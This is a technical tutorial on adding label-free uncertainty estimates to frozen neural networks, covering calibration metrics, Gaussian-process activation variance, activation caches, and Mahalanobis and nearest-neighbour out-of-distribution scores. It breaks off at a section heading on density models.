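# Adding uncertainty estimates to a trained neural network without retraining it or using labels

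## Uncertainty in a trained network: what is missing and what can be added

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit examples with known answers, called labels. The trained network then returns a prediction for any input of the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Post-hoc uncertainty estimation adds a measure of how far to trust each prediction, without changing the trained weights. One family of these methods uses the internal values that the network computes on its training inputs, and needs no labels.

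A trained network can be highly confident in a wrong answer, which is the problem such methods try to address. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.69% of the test images. They then gave it images of letters in printed typefaces, for which none of the ten possible answers is correct. Its average confidence in its top digit was 92% for the letters and 91% for images of random noise. Someone who saw only an output such as "4, with 92% confidence" could easily have assumed that the image showed an ordinary digit. This matters most when nobody checks the predictions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe deployed image classifiers that accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors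 are not reviewed.

### From input to confidence

A network computes in layers. Layer $\ell$ takes the vector of numbers $h_{\ell-1}$ from the layer before it and computes

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \phi(z_\ell),$$

where the matrix $W_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ hold the weights. The entries of $z_\ell$ are the pre-activations and the entries of $h_\ell$ the activations. The function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A frozen network, or backbone, is one whose weights no longer change.

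The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the network's confidence. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87, because the exponential in the softmax magnifies differences between logits.

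This calculation does not refer to the training data. The probabilities must sum to one, so a digit classifier shown a letter still divides 100% of the probability among the digits. Moving an input further from the training data can even raise the confidence. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a straight path leading away from the data eventually enters a final linear piece, where the logits change in proportion to the distance travelled. Unless the top logits tie, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) concludes that a technique working only on the classifier's output cannot recognise such inputs.

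The layers before the output hold more information than the softmax confidence does. In one widely used image model that Shin and Kim examined, the last hidden layer gives 768 numbers per image, and softmax confidence compresses them into one. Near any given image, the confidence responds to small changes along a single direction in the 768-dimensional space and stays almost unchanged along the 767 directions at right angles to it. This holds only locally, because the sensitive direction differs from image to image, and it does not show that the other directions contain anything useful. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, provide some evidence that they do. Without retraining the network, they measured how far test images lay from the training data in its internal representation, and found that accuracy improved significantly once they discarded predictions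 for images in sparsely populated regions.

### Too little data, or too much noise

The printed letters are a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data. Training the classifier on labelled letters as well would largely remove it. A scrawl that half of readers take for a 1 and half for a 7 is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the outcome itself and would remain however many similar scrawls were added to the training data.

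Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. If the scanner also recorded the order of the pen strokes, the scrawl might no longer be ambiguous. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also differ in breadth. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes errors in the form of the model as well as gaps in the data. A method based only on where the training inputs lie can detect those gaps, but not whether the model has the wrong form.

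An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the reference inputs, usually the training inputs. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. For a digit classifier, a rotated or blurred digit still has a correct class, so one can check the predicted probabilities against it. A letter belongs to none of the ten classes, so one can only check that the uncertainty rises.

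### Measuring uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, with $\hat Y$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

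Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and the other 40 have confidence 0.6. If 48 of the 60 are right, accuracy in that bin is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If 26 of the 40 are right, accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

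A low ECE is easy to get in a useless way. As Ovadia and colleagues point out, a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) closes that loophole by scoring the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The negative log-likelihood is 0.11 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives 0.01. Only the true probabilities minimise its expected value, but a few confident errors can dominate the average.

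Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, whereas an older 5-layer network was close to calibrated. This result prompted much of the later work on calibration, but it does not reliably apply to any particular network today. Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures something else, namely how well an uncertainty score $S$ separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones:

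$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

for one randomly chosen input of each kind. Suppose two letters score 0.9 and 0.4 and two digits score 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four letter–digit pairs, the letter scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can detect unfamiliar inputs well even when its probabilities are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was 92% confident on letters, which makes no sense as a probability. Yet using low confidence to detect letters gave an AUROC of 0.85, because confidence on real digits tended to be even higher. Conversely, a classifier can be well calibrated on digits even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish them from letters.

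Detecting unfamiliar inputs also differs from predicting mistakes on familiar ones. Shin and Kim report that methods built to detect OOD inputs from internal features are consistently worse than plain softmax confidence at identifying a classifier's errors. A high AUROC for separating letters from digits is therefore no evidence that the score can identify digits the classifier gets wrong, such as a badly written 7.

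Temperature scaling, the standard correction for miscalibration, divides all logits by one positive number, fitted by minimising negative log-likelihood on fresh labelled examples (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Because that number is the same for every input, it does not adjust for unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature-scaled image classifiers had low expected calibration error on ordinary test images, but that this error increased significantly as they distorted the images more.

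### A variance that contains no outcomes

What is needed, then, is a quantity that grows as an input moves away from the training data. Gaussian processes supply one. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values of the function at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients fix it. The mean function $m(z)$ gives the expected value at each point, and the kernel $k(z, z')$ gives the covariance between the values at two points. A common kernel is

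$$k(z, z') = c^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\lambda^2}\right),$$

which is close to $c^2$ for neighbouring points and close to zero for distant ones. The length-scale $\lambda$ decides what counts as near.

Now suppose that someone has observed noisy values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the function at points $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with noise variance $s^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed points, and $\mathbf{k}$ the vector of kernel values between a new point $z$ and each observed one. With a prior mean of zero, the updated distribution at $z$ is Gaussian, with

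$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}^T (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}^T (K + s^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}.$$

The term $k(z,z)$ is the uncertainty before any data, and the subtracted term is how much the observations reduce it. With a single observed point, $c = \lambda = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.01$, the variance is 0.01 at the observed point, 0.64 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3.

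The variance depends only on the inputs, since the observed outcomes $y$ appear only in the mean. Rasmussen and Williams note this property of the Gaussian distribution in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). It makes a label-free method possible. If the points $z_i$ are stored activations of the training inputs and the trained network supplies the mean, the variance can be computed without labels. Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), which Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, takes this approach.

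The formula treats the kernel as given. In ordinary regression, people often choose the length-scale by maximising the probability of the observed $y$, which requires labels. A label-free method has to set it some other way, for example from the spread of the stored activations. The choice can change the variance greatly. In the one-point example, the variance at distance 1 is 0.11 if the length-scale is 3 and almost exactly 1 if it is 0.3. Without labels, we can't tell which length-scale is right. So the variance may rank inputs sensibly by unfamiliarity while its absolute size means little.

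The other limit is that the variance leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, because it measures distance from the data, which is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. If the scrawl between 1 and 7 lies among thousands of stored digits, its variance is low, even though it is equally likely to be either digit.

### The setting, and the case for it

Bergna and colleagues state the practical conditions. The weights stay fixed. A set of reference inputs is available, normally the training inputs or a sample of them, and their labels are not needed. One offline pass through the network produces their activations, which are stored as the cache. Each prediction should then take little more computation than before, since it needs only a single pass through the network and a comparison with the cache. A component that adds an uncertainty estimate to a frozen network in this way is a post-hoc module.

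*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, calls a method "post-hoc" if it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Such a method may still use labels, as temperature scaling does. The detector that Shin and Kim propose doesn't train the network either, but it stores features only from training images that the network classified correctly, grouped by class, and it tunes a mixing weight on labelled validation images.

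Even when attaching the module requires no labels, its uncertainty estimates depend on the labels used to train the network. Those labels shaped the weights, which determine which inputs have similar activations. For example, a network trained to tell digits apart does not need to preserve the texture of the paper. If it has discarded that information, no method that relies on the activations can detect that an image is on unusual paper. Testing also requires labels, since ECE and NLL both compare predictions with true answers.

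Retraining a network with uncertainty in mind is often the stronger option, but sometimes it is too expensive, or impossible because the organisation running the network received the weights without the training pipeline. Labels may also be unavailable. A hospital may hold thousands of scans that no specialist has annotated, and annotating them is expensive.

The remaining reason is that someone may already have tested and approved the network's predictions. A replacement would need its own testing and might be worse. In *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024) observe that networks that treat their weights as uncertain often predict less accurately than the same kind of network trained normally. They prefer to keep the trained network's output as the mean and add error bars around it.

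Mattei and Loureiro show that temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. It does change the probabilities, so Bergna and colleagues are also right to list it among the methods that fail to preserve the network's prediction. This change is harmless in a system that acts only on the class. But if a car brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 5%, changing the probabilities changes when it brakes, and the approval would have to cover that.

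## Collecting the activations

Building the cache involves choosing the reference inputs and one or more layers, running the inputs through the frozen network once, storing the vectors those layers produce, and compressing them if they take up too much space. The choice of inputs, layers and stored vectors can change the uncertainty estimates considerably.

### Running the pass and storing the vectors

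The pass should treat the reference inputs exactly as the deployed network will treat later ones, with the same preprocessing and without the random distortions that many people add during training. Otherwise the cached vectors will differ from later ones for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The cache is valid only for the weights that produced it, so anyone who retrains the network has to run the pass again.

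A simple image classifier gives one vector per image at each layer. A language model gives one per token (a word or part of a word), so its cache grows much faster. At 4 bytes per number, 100,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers take up

$$100{,}000 \times 3{,}072 \times 4 \approx 1.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.2 GB per layer. Bergna and colleagues attached GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta whose vectors have that length, and logged about 12 million vectors at each chosen layer. Uncompressed, that comes to about 147 GB per layer. They name memory as the method's main limitation.

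Methods that need only the mean and covariance of the vectors avoid most of this cost. One can add up the vectors $z_i$ and the products $z_i z_i^T$ during the pass and discard each vector afterwards:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^T - \mu\mu^T.$$

For vectors of 3,072 numbers, $\Sigma$ takes up 38 MB regardless of the number of inputs. Its size grows with the square of the vector's length, which is a problem for networks that label every pixel of an image. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating the covariance took at most a few minutes for vectors of 10,000 numbers, but the time rose abruptly for longer vectors.

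### Which inputs to use

The training inputs are the natural choice for collecting activations, because the network learned from them. A random subset takes less computation but can miss rare cases. If 200 of 100,000 training images show an unusual type of digit, a 1% sample will contain about two of them, and later digits of that type may look unfamiliar even though the network trained on 200.

People who download a network often cannot get its training data and have to use a substitute. The module then measures how unfamiliar an input is relative to that substitute. For LLaMA, Bergna and colleagues built the cache from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested whether the module could distinguish Wikipedia articles from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They concede that the web pages were most likely OOD only for their method, not for LLaMA. A high score in that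 test means that a text is unlike Wikipedia, but LLaMA may still have been trained on similar text.

The opposite error, in which inputs unlike the training data score as familiar, is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital buys a scan classifier and builds the cache from its own scans, including some from a type of scanner absent from the training data. Later scans from that type of scanner will score as familiar, although the network may be unreliable on them.

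Researchers may also deliberately choose a reference set other than the training data. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen network that detects coughs in audio recordings. The reference set contained only coughs that the network had detected correctly, so the score measures how unlike a confirmed cough a recording is. Selecting those coughs required labels. Similarly, if someone has approved a network after testing it on certain inputs, using those inputs as the reference set shows whether a new input resembles the ones they tested.

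### Training inputs look too familiar

A network's activations on its training inputs are not typical of its activations on new inputs of the same kind, because training fits the network to the training inputs. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several image classifiers on five datasets until they made no errors on the training images, and then kept training. They measured how widely the last hidden layer's activations spread around their class mean, relative to the distance between classes. This spread often shrank almost to zero on the training images, but stayed clearly larger on test images in every setting.

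The gap depends on how the network was trained. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread grew on the training images and shrank on the test images. In a preliminary experiment with a small network, the first layer collapsed least. They also note that networks that see each example less than once, as many language models do, don't collapse in this way. Some difference can still remain. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes attacks, including some on language models, that use hidden activations to infer whether an example was in the training data.

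Fitting a mean and covariance makes the reference inputs look still more familiar, whether or not the network trained on them. If $n$ vectors of length $d$ determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance of those same vectors from $\mu$ averages exactly $d$, whatever the data look like. (Mahalanobis distance is distance from a mean, measured in units of the data's own spread in each direction.) For fresh vectors from the same Gaussian distribution the average is about

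$$\frac{d}{1 - d/n}.$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 2{,}000$, a typical distance is 31.6 for the reference vectors and 44.7 for fresh ones. With $n = 100{,}000$, the two are almost equal, at 31.6 and 31.8.

Solkhan and colleagues found a gap of this size when they split a collection of recordings in half and fitted the mean and covariance to the correctly detected coughs in the first half. Those coughs had a mean distance of 30.8, against 44.7 for correctly detected coughs in the second half. By the formula, 30.8 suggests vectors of roughly 950 numbers, and the second half held 1,899 such coughs. If the first half held a similar number, fitting alone could explain nearly the whole gap. Because of this gap, a cut-off of 39.5, which worked best on the first half, let the system report 71% of the coughs there but only 21% in the second half.

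Any threshold set on the cached inputs has this problem. Suppose a score is the distance from a mean along one direction, and the scored activations are Gaussian, with a spread 1.5 times as wide for fresh inputs as for cached ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the cached inputs will flag 19% of ordinary fresh ones. Leaving each cached input out of the cache when scoring it removes the fitting effect but not the training effect, because the network was still trained on that input.

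The remedy is to choose the threshold using ordinary inputs that were neither used to train the network nor stored in the cache. These inputs don't need labels, but they should include unusual examples. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) used labelled inputs that the network had not trained on to learn how quickly trust in its predictions should fall with distance. Removing the most distant of these inputs typically harmed performance on out-of-distribution data much more than removing the same number at random.

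Caching activations from training inputs also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who has both the network and the uncompressed vectors can run a person's record through the network and look for an exact match in the cache. A cache built from medical records therefore needs the same protection as the records.

### Which layer to use

Each layer can lose information about the input but cannot add any, so early layers keep details that later ones discard. Postels, Blum and colleagues studied how this affects uncertainty estimates in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (2020). They fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations at several depths and scored each new input by how improbable its activations were. As they gradually rotated test images or added noise to them, scores from early layers responded sooner. Scores from late layers behaved more like the disagreement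 among separately trained networks (an ensemble).

Early layers detected OOD inputs better than deep layers in some tests and worse in others. For a network trained on digits and tested on images of clothing, the AUROC fell from 0.975 at the first layer to 0.811 at the tenth. For a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, it rose from 0.042 at the first layer to 0.736 at the deepest layer tested. An AUROC of 0.042 means that, at the first layer, house numbers nearly always scored as more familiar than photographs of the kind the network had trained on.

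Bergna and colleagues tried GAPA at each layer of a four-layer digit classifier, again with images of clothing as the OOD inputs:

| Layers with GAPA | NLL on digits | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.915 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.951 |
| All four | 0.142 | 0.953 |

Layer 4 detected clothing best among the single layers, but it gave clearly worse probabilities for digits than layer 3. Using all four layers made the probabilities worse still and barely improved detection. The choice between layers 3 and 4 therefore depends on whether detecting unfamiliar inputs matters more than good probabilities on ordinary ones.

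These results are the opposite of those of Postels and colleagues, who found the first layer best for the same pair of datasets. The two studies used different networks, but the difference in methods may matter more. Postels and colleagues take the score directly from the chosen layer, whereas GAPA passes a variance on to the output through the later layers, which can weaken or amplify it. A layer that works well for one method may therefore work poorly for another.

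Newer work on larger image networks also found no layer that is always best. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of network and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped some networks a lot and others hardly at all, and the best combination varied by dataset. The study used confidence scores computed at each layer rather than distances from a cache, so it is only indirect evidence for cache-based methods. In medical imaging, *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that the useful depth depends on the type of imaging.

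Meza De la Jara and colleagues propose a way to choose layers without labels or OOD examples. Their method computes scores for ordinary inputs under each combination of layers and picks the combination whose scores are most concentrated. They tested it on a network trained to match images with captions, using thresholds that let through 95% of ordinary images. The share of OOD images that got through fell from 42% to 31% on average over four image collections, but on one of the four it rose from 37% to 46%. Concentrated scores on ordinary inputs do not guarantee that OOD inputs will score differently. One pass produces the activations of every layer, so it makes sense to store those of several layers and compare them on whatever test data are available.

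### How many vectors to keep, and which ones

Bergna and colleagues also varied the number of stored vectors for the digit classifier, with GAPA at layer 4:

| Stored vectors | NLL | OOD AUROC | Set-up (s) | Inference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.897 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.246 | 0.898 | 185 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.181 | 0.933 | 213 | 10.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.139 | 0.947 | 248 | 12.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.119 | 0.953 | 302 | 16.9 |
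| 55,000 | 0.117 | 0.953 | 456 | 20.4 |

Increasing the cache from 10 to 1,000 vectors barely helped, probably because most digits were still far from any stored vector. Removing data points can only raise a Gaussian process's variance, so a sparse cache makes the module too uncertain about ordinary digits. The gains levelled off at about 40,000 vectors. Bergna and colleagues conclude that a moderate number is enough, but 40,000 is nearly three quarters of the largest cache they tried.

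The selection method explains part of this. The sweep used farthest-first selection, which starts from an arbitrary vector and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. This covers the full range of the cache, but the early choices are mostly outliers, and the dense regions where ordinary inputs lie get few points. Random selection picks most of its points from those dense regions. On a classifier of clothing images, 5,000 random vectors gave a negative log-likelihood of 0.394, compared with 0.470 for farthest-first selection. At 40,000 vectors the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.359 for random selection and 0.355 for farthest-first.

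The third option, k-means, groups the vectors into clusters and stores the average of each. It repeatedly assigns every vector to the nearest average and recomputes the averages. In tests by Bergna and colleagues, its performance levelled off with far fewer vectors than that of farthest-first selection, and on LLaMA it did better than random selection. K-means is the best-supported default of the three, though the evidence comes from only a few networks.

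Shortening the vectors also saves storage. Postels and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the reference vectors vary most. Reducing 3,072 numbers to 256 would shrink the 1.2 GB store to about 100 MB. But an unfamiliar input may differ from the reference inputs mainly in a direction where they hardly vary, and the reduction would discard that direction.

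## Scoring an input by its distance from the training activations

The simplest modules use the cache to compute a single score for how unfamiliar an input is. They don't change the network's predictions or probabilities, so its operators can keep acting on those and use the score only to choose which inputs a person should check.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the cached vectors follow one Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The log of its density at a new vector $z$ is

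$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) + \text{constant}.$$

The inputs with the lowest density are therefore those with the largest

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

which is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ takes no labels. The module inverts $\Sigma$ once per network, at a cost that Ziomek and colleagues describe as negligible compared with training.

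For a small example, take two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.4/0.36 = 1.1 and 3.6/0.36 = 10. At (1, −1), each activation is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is rare. Under this Gaussian, 57% of reference inputs have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (1, 1), and only 0.7% have a larger one than (1, −1).

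Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as a sum over the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $\Sigma$, which are the directions in which the data vary independently:

$$D^2(z) = \sum_i \frac{\left(u_i^T (z-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. In the example the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.2 along the one through (1, −1). A deviation counts for more where the reference inputs hardly vary. (When only the last layer's weights are uncertain, the variance of the prediction has a similar form.)

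When Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance from only some of the directions, OOD detection on one image network worked best with mainly these low-variance directions, which principal component analysis would have discarded. But dividing by the variance also makes the score fragile, because a variance that happens to be nearly zero can dominate the sum. If there are fewer vectors than numbers per vector, some variances are exactly zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to every variance to prevent this. *Open Horizons* (2025) uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix in a proportion computed from the data.

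### One mean per class

A single Gaussian fits badly when the cached vectors form separate clusters, as they often do in the last hidden layer of a classifier. Suppose an activation has mean −5 in one class and 5 in another, with variance 1 within each, and the two classes are equally common. A Gaussian fitted to both classes together has mean 0 and variance 26. An input with activation 0 then has a squared distance of 0, which rates it as familiar as possible, although it lies five standard deviations from either class mean. An input at a class mean has a squared distance of 0.96, so it is rated less familiar.

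Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class $c$ its own mean $\mu_c$ and used one covariance for the spread around all the class means:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^T, \qquad D^2_{\text{class}}(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The input at 0 now scores 25 and the one at the centre of a class scores 0.

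Their justification starts from Bayes' rule. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, and $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs in class $c$, the probability of each class is a softmax over the logits

$$\mu_c^T \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^T \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c.$$

These are linear in $z$, like the logits from a network's last layer, because the term $z^T \Sigma^{-1} z$ is the same for every class and cancels. Under this model, the softmax therefore discards information about how far an input lies from all the classes, which the Mahalanobis distance retains.

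Activations with other distributions can also lead to a softmax, so a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian activations. Lee and colleagues say only that the activations "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax. This is better evidence that the means are in the right places than that the activations around them are Gaussian.

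Without labels, one can compute class means by grouping the cached vectors by the network's predicted class. The means are almost the same as those computed with labels if the network classifies nearly all the training inputs correctly. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which looks for abnormalities in tissue images, also uses the predicted class when scoring a new input. It measures the distance to that class's mean, even if another class mean is nearer, because it sets a separate threshold for each predicted class.

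Lee and colleagues tested a 34-layer network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with house numbers as the OOD inputs. With each threshold set to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer detected 55%. Two additions raised this to 96%. One shifts each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it, which requires an extra gradient computation. The other combines the distances from several layers, using weights learned from validation examples. For a module that only reads the activations, 55% is a more realistic estimate. Ziomek and colleagues found that averaging the distances from several layers, without fitting any weights, helped in deeper networks.

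### Why the length of a vector matters

In high dimensions, vectors from a Gaussian distribution have nearly equal lengths. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent Gaussian activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has a length of 32, give or take about 0.7. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured the lengths of an image network's 1,024-dimensional activation vectors. The lengths varied far more, both between and within classes, than they would under the fitted Gaussians.

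This variation in vector length distorts the score. Short vectors lie near the origin whatever their direction, so they are close to the mean of any class whose own vectors are short. Müller and Hein found that inputs with short vectors got low distances whether or not they were OOD. Single-colour images, including completely black ones, often produce weak activations and hence short vectors, so a detector can accept them as familiar. On 17 sets of such simple synthetic images, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted more than 10% of the images in 5 sets for one network, 10 for another and 14 for a third.

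The repair is to divide each vector by its length before computing the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new vector:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

Scaling to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction counts. Vectors of equal length cannot be exactly Gaussian, but in Müller and Hein's tests the scaled vectors were closer to Gaussian than the unscaled ones, and their spread was more similar from class to class. With the scaling, none of the three networks failed on any of the 17 sets.

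Their main experiment covered 44 networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, these are the shares of OOD images that also got through, averaged over five OOD collections and all 44 networks:

| Score | Needs labels | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 52.7% |
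| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | Yes | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | Yes | 34.9% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the label-free distance from the class distance, so that an input does not score highly just for differing in ways that are common across the reference set. Scaling the vectors to unit length improved the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The largest gain cut the share of accepted OOD images from 95.5% to 44.5%. On the other three networks, that share rose by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Two of those three came from a training recipe that already gives vectors of nearly Gaussian length, so scaling had little to correct.

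Even the best method in the table accepts about a third of OOD images while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. All the Mahalanobis scores in the table use class means, so they are weak evidence of how well the label-free form would do.

Janiak and colleagues found a smaller benefit from unit length. They replaced the divisor $\lVert z \rVert$ with $\lVert z \rVert^\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves the vectors unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives unit length. Across 12 image networks, the average share of OOD images accepted was 37.2% with $\beta = 0$ and 36.0% with $\beta = 1$. It was 35.3% when they chose $\beta$ for each network from the geometry of its ordinary activations, without OOD examples. On one large network, scaling to unit length raised the share from 25.3% to 28.2%. Unit length is a sensible default, but its benefit depends heavily on the network. A network's accuracy doesn't reliably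 predict detection either, since networks more than ten percentage points apart in accuracy often detected OOD images equally well.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A score can also use the cached vectors directly. The $k$-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new vector to the $k$-th closest vector in the cache:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

It needs no labels and assumes no particular shape for the distribution of activations. In the example with class means at −5 and 5, an input at 0 gets a high score because no cached vectors lie near it. People usually scale the vectors to unit length here too, which makes the squared distance between two of them equal to $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

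Choosing $k$ involves a trade-off. With $k = 1$, one corrupted image in the cache makes every similar image look familiar, but with $k = 50$, a legitimate type of input with only 20 cached examples always looks unfamiliar.

The method also requires storing and searching the vectors. Comparing one new vector of 3,072 numbers with 100,000 cached ones takes about 300 million multiplications, while the label-free Mahalanobis distance takes about 9 million. Approximate search can reduce the gap.

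In Müller and Hein's ImageNet tests, the nearest-neighbour score was clearly worse than Mahalanobis distance. Across eight networks trained on a smaller 100-class image dataset, it did slightly better than unscaled Mahalanobis distance (50.9% of OOD images accepted, against 52.5%) and worse than the scaled version (44.1%). One likely reason is that the nearest-neighbour score relies on individual vectors, which are sparse in hundreds of dimensions, while a covariance matrix pools all of them. It also used no labels. When labels are unavailable, it is still a reasonable choice if the data form clusters that a single Gaussian would merge.

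### Density models on embeddings

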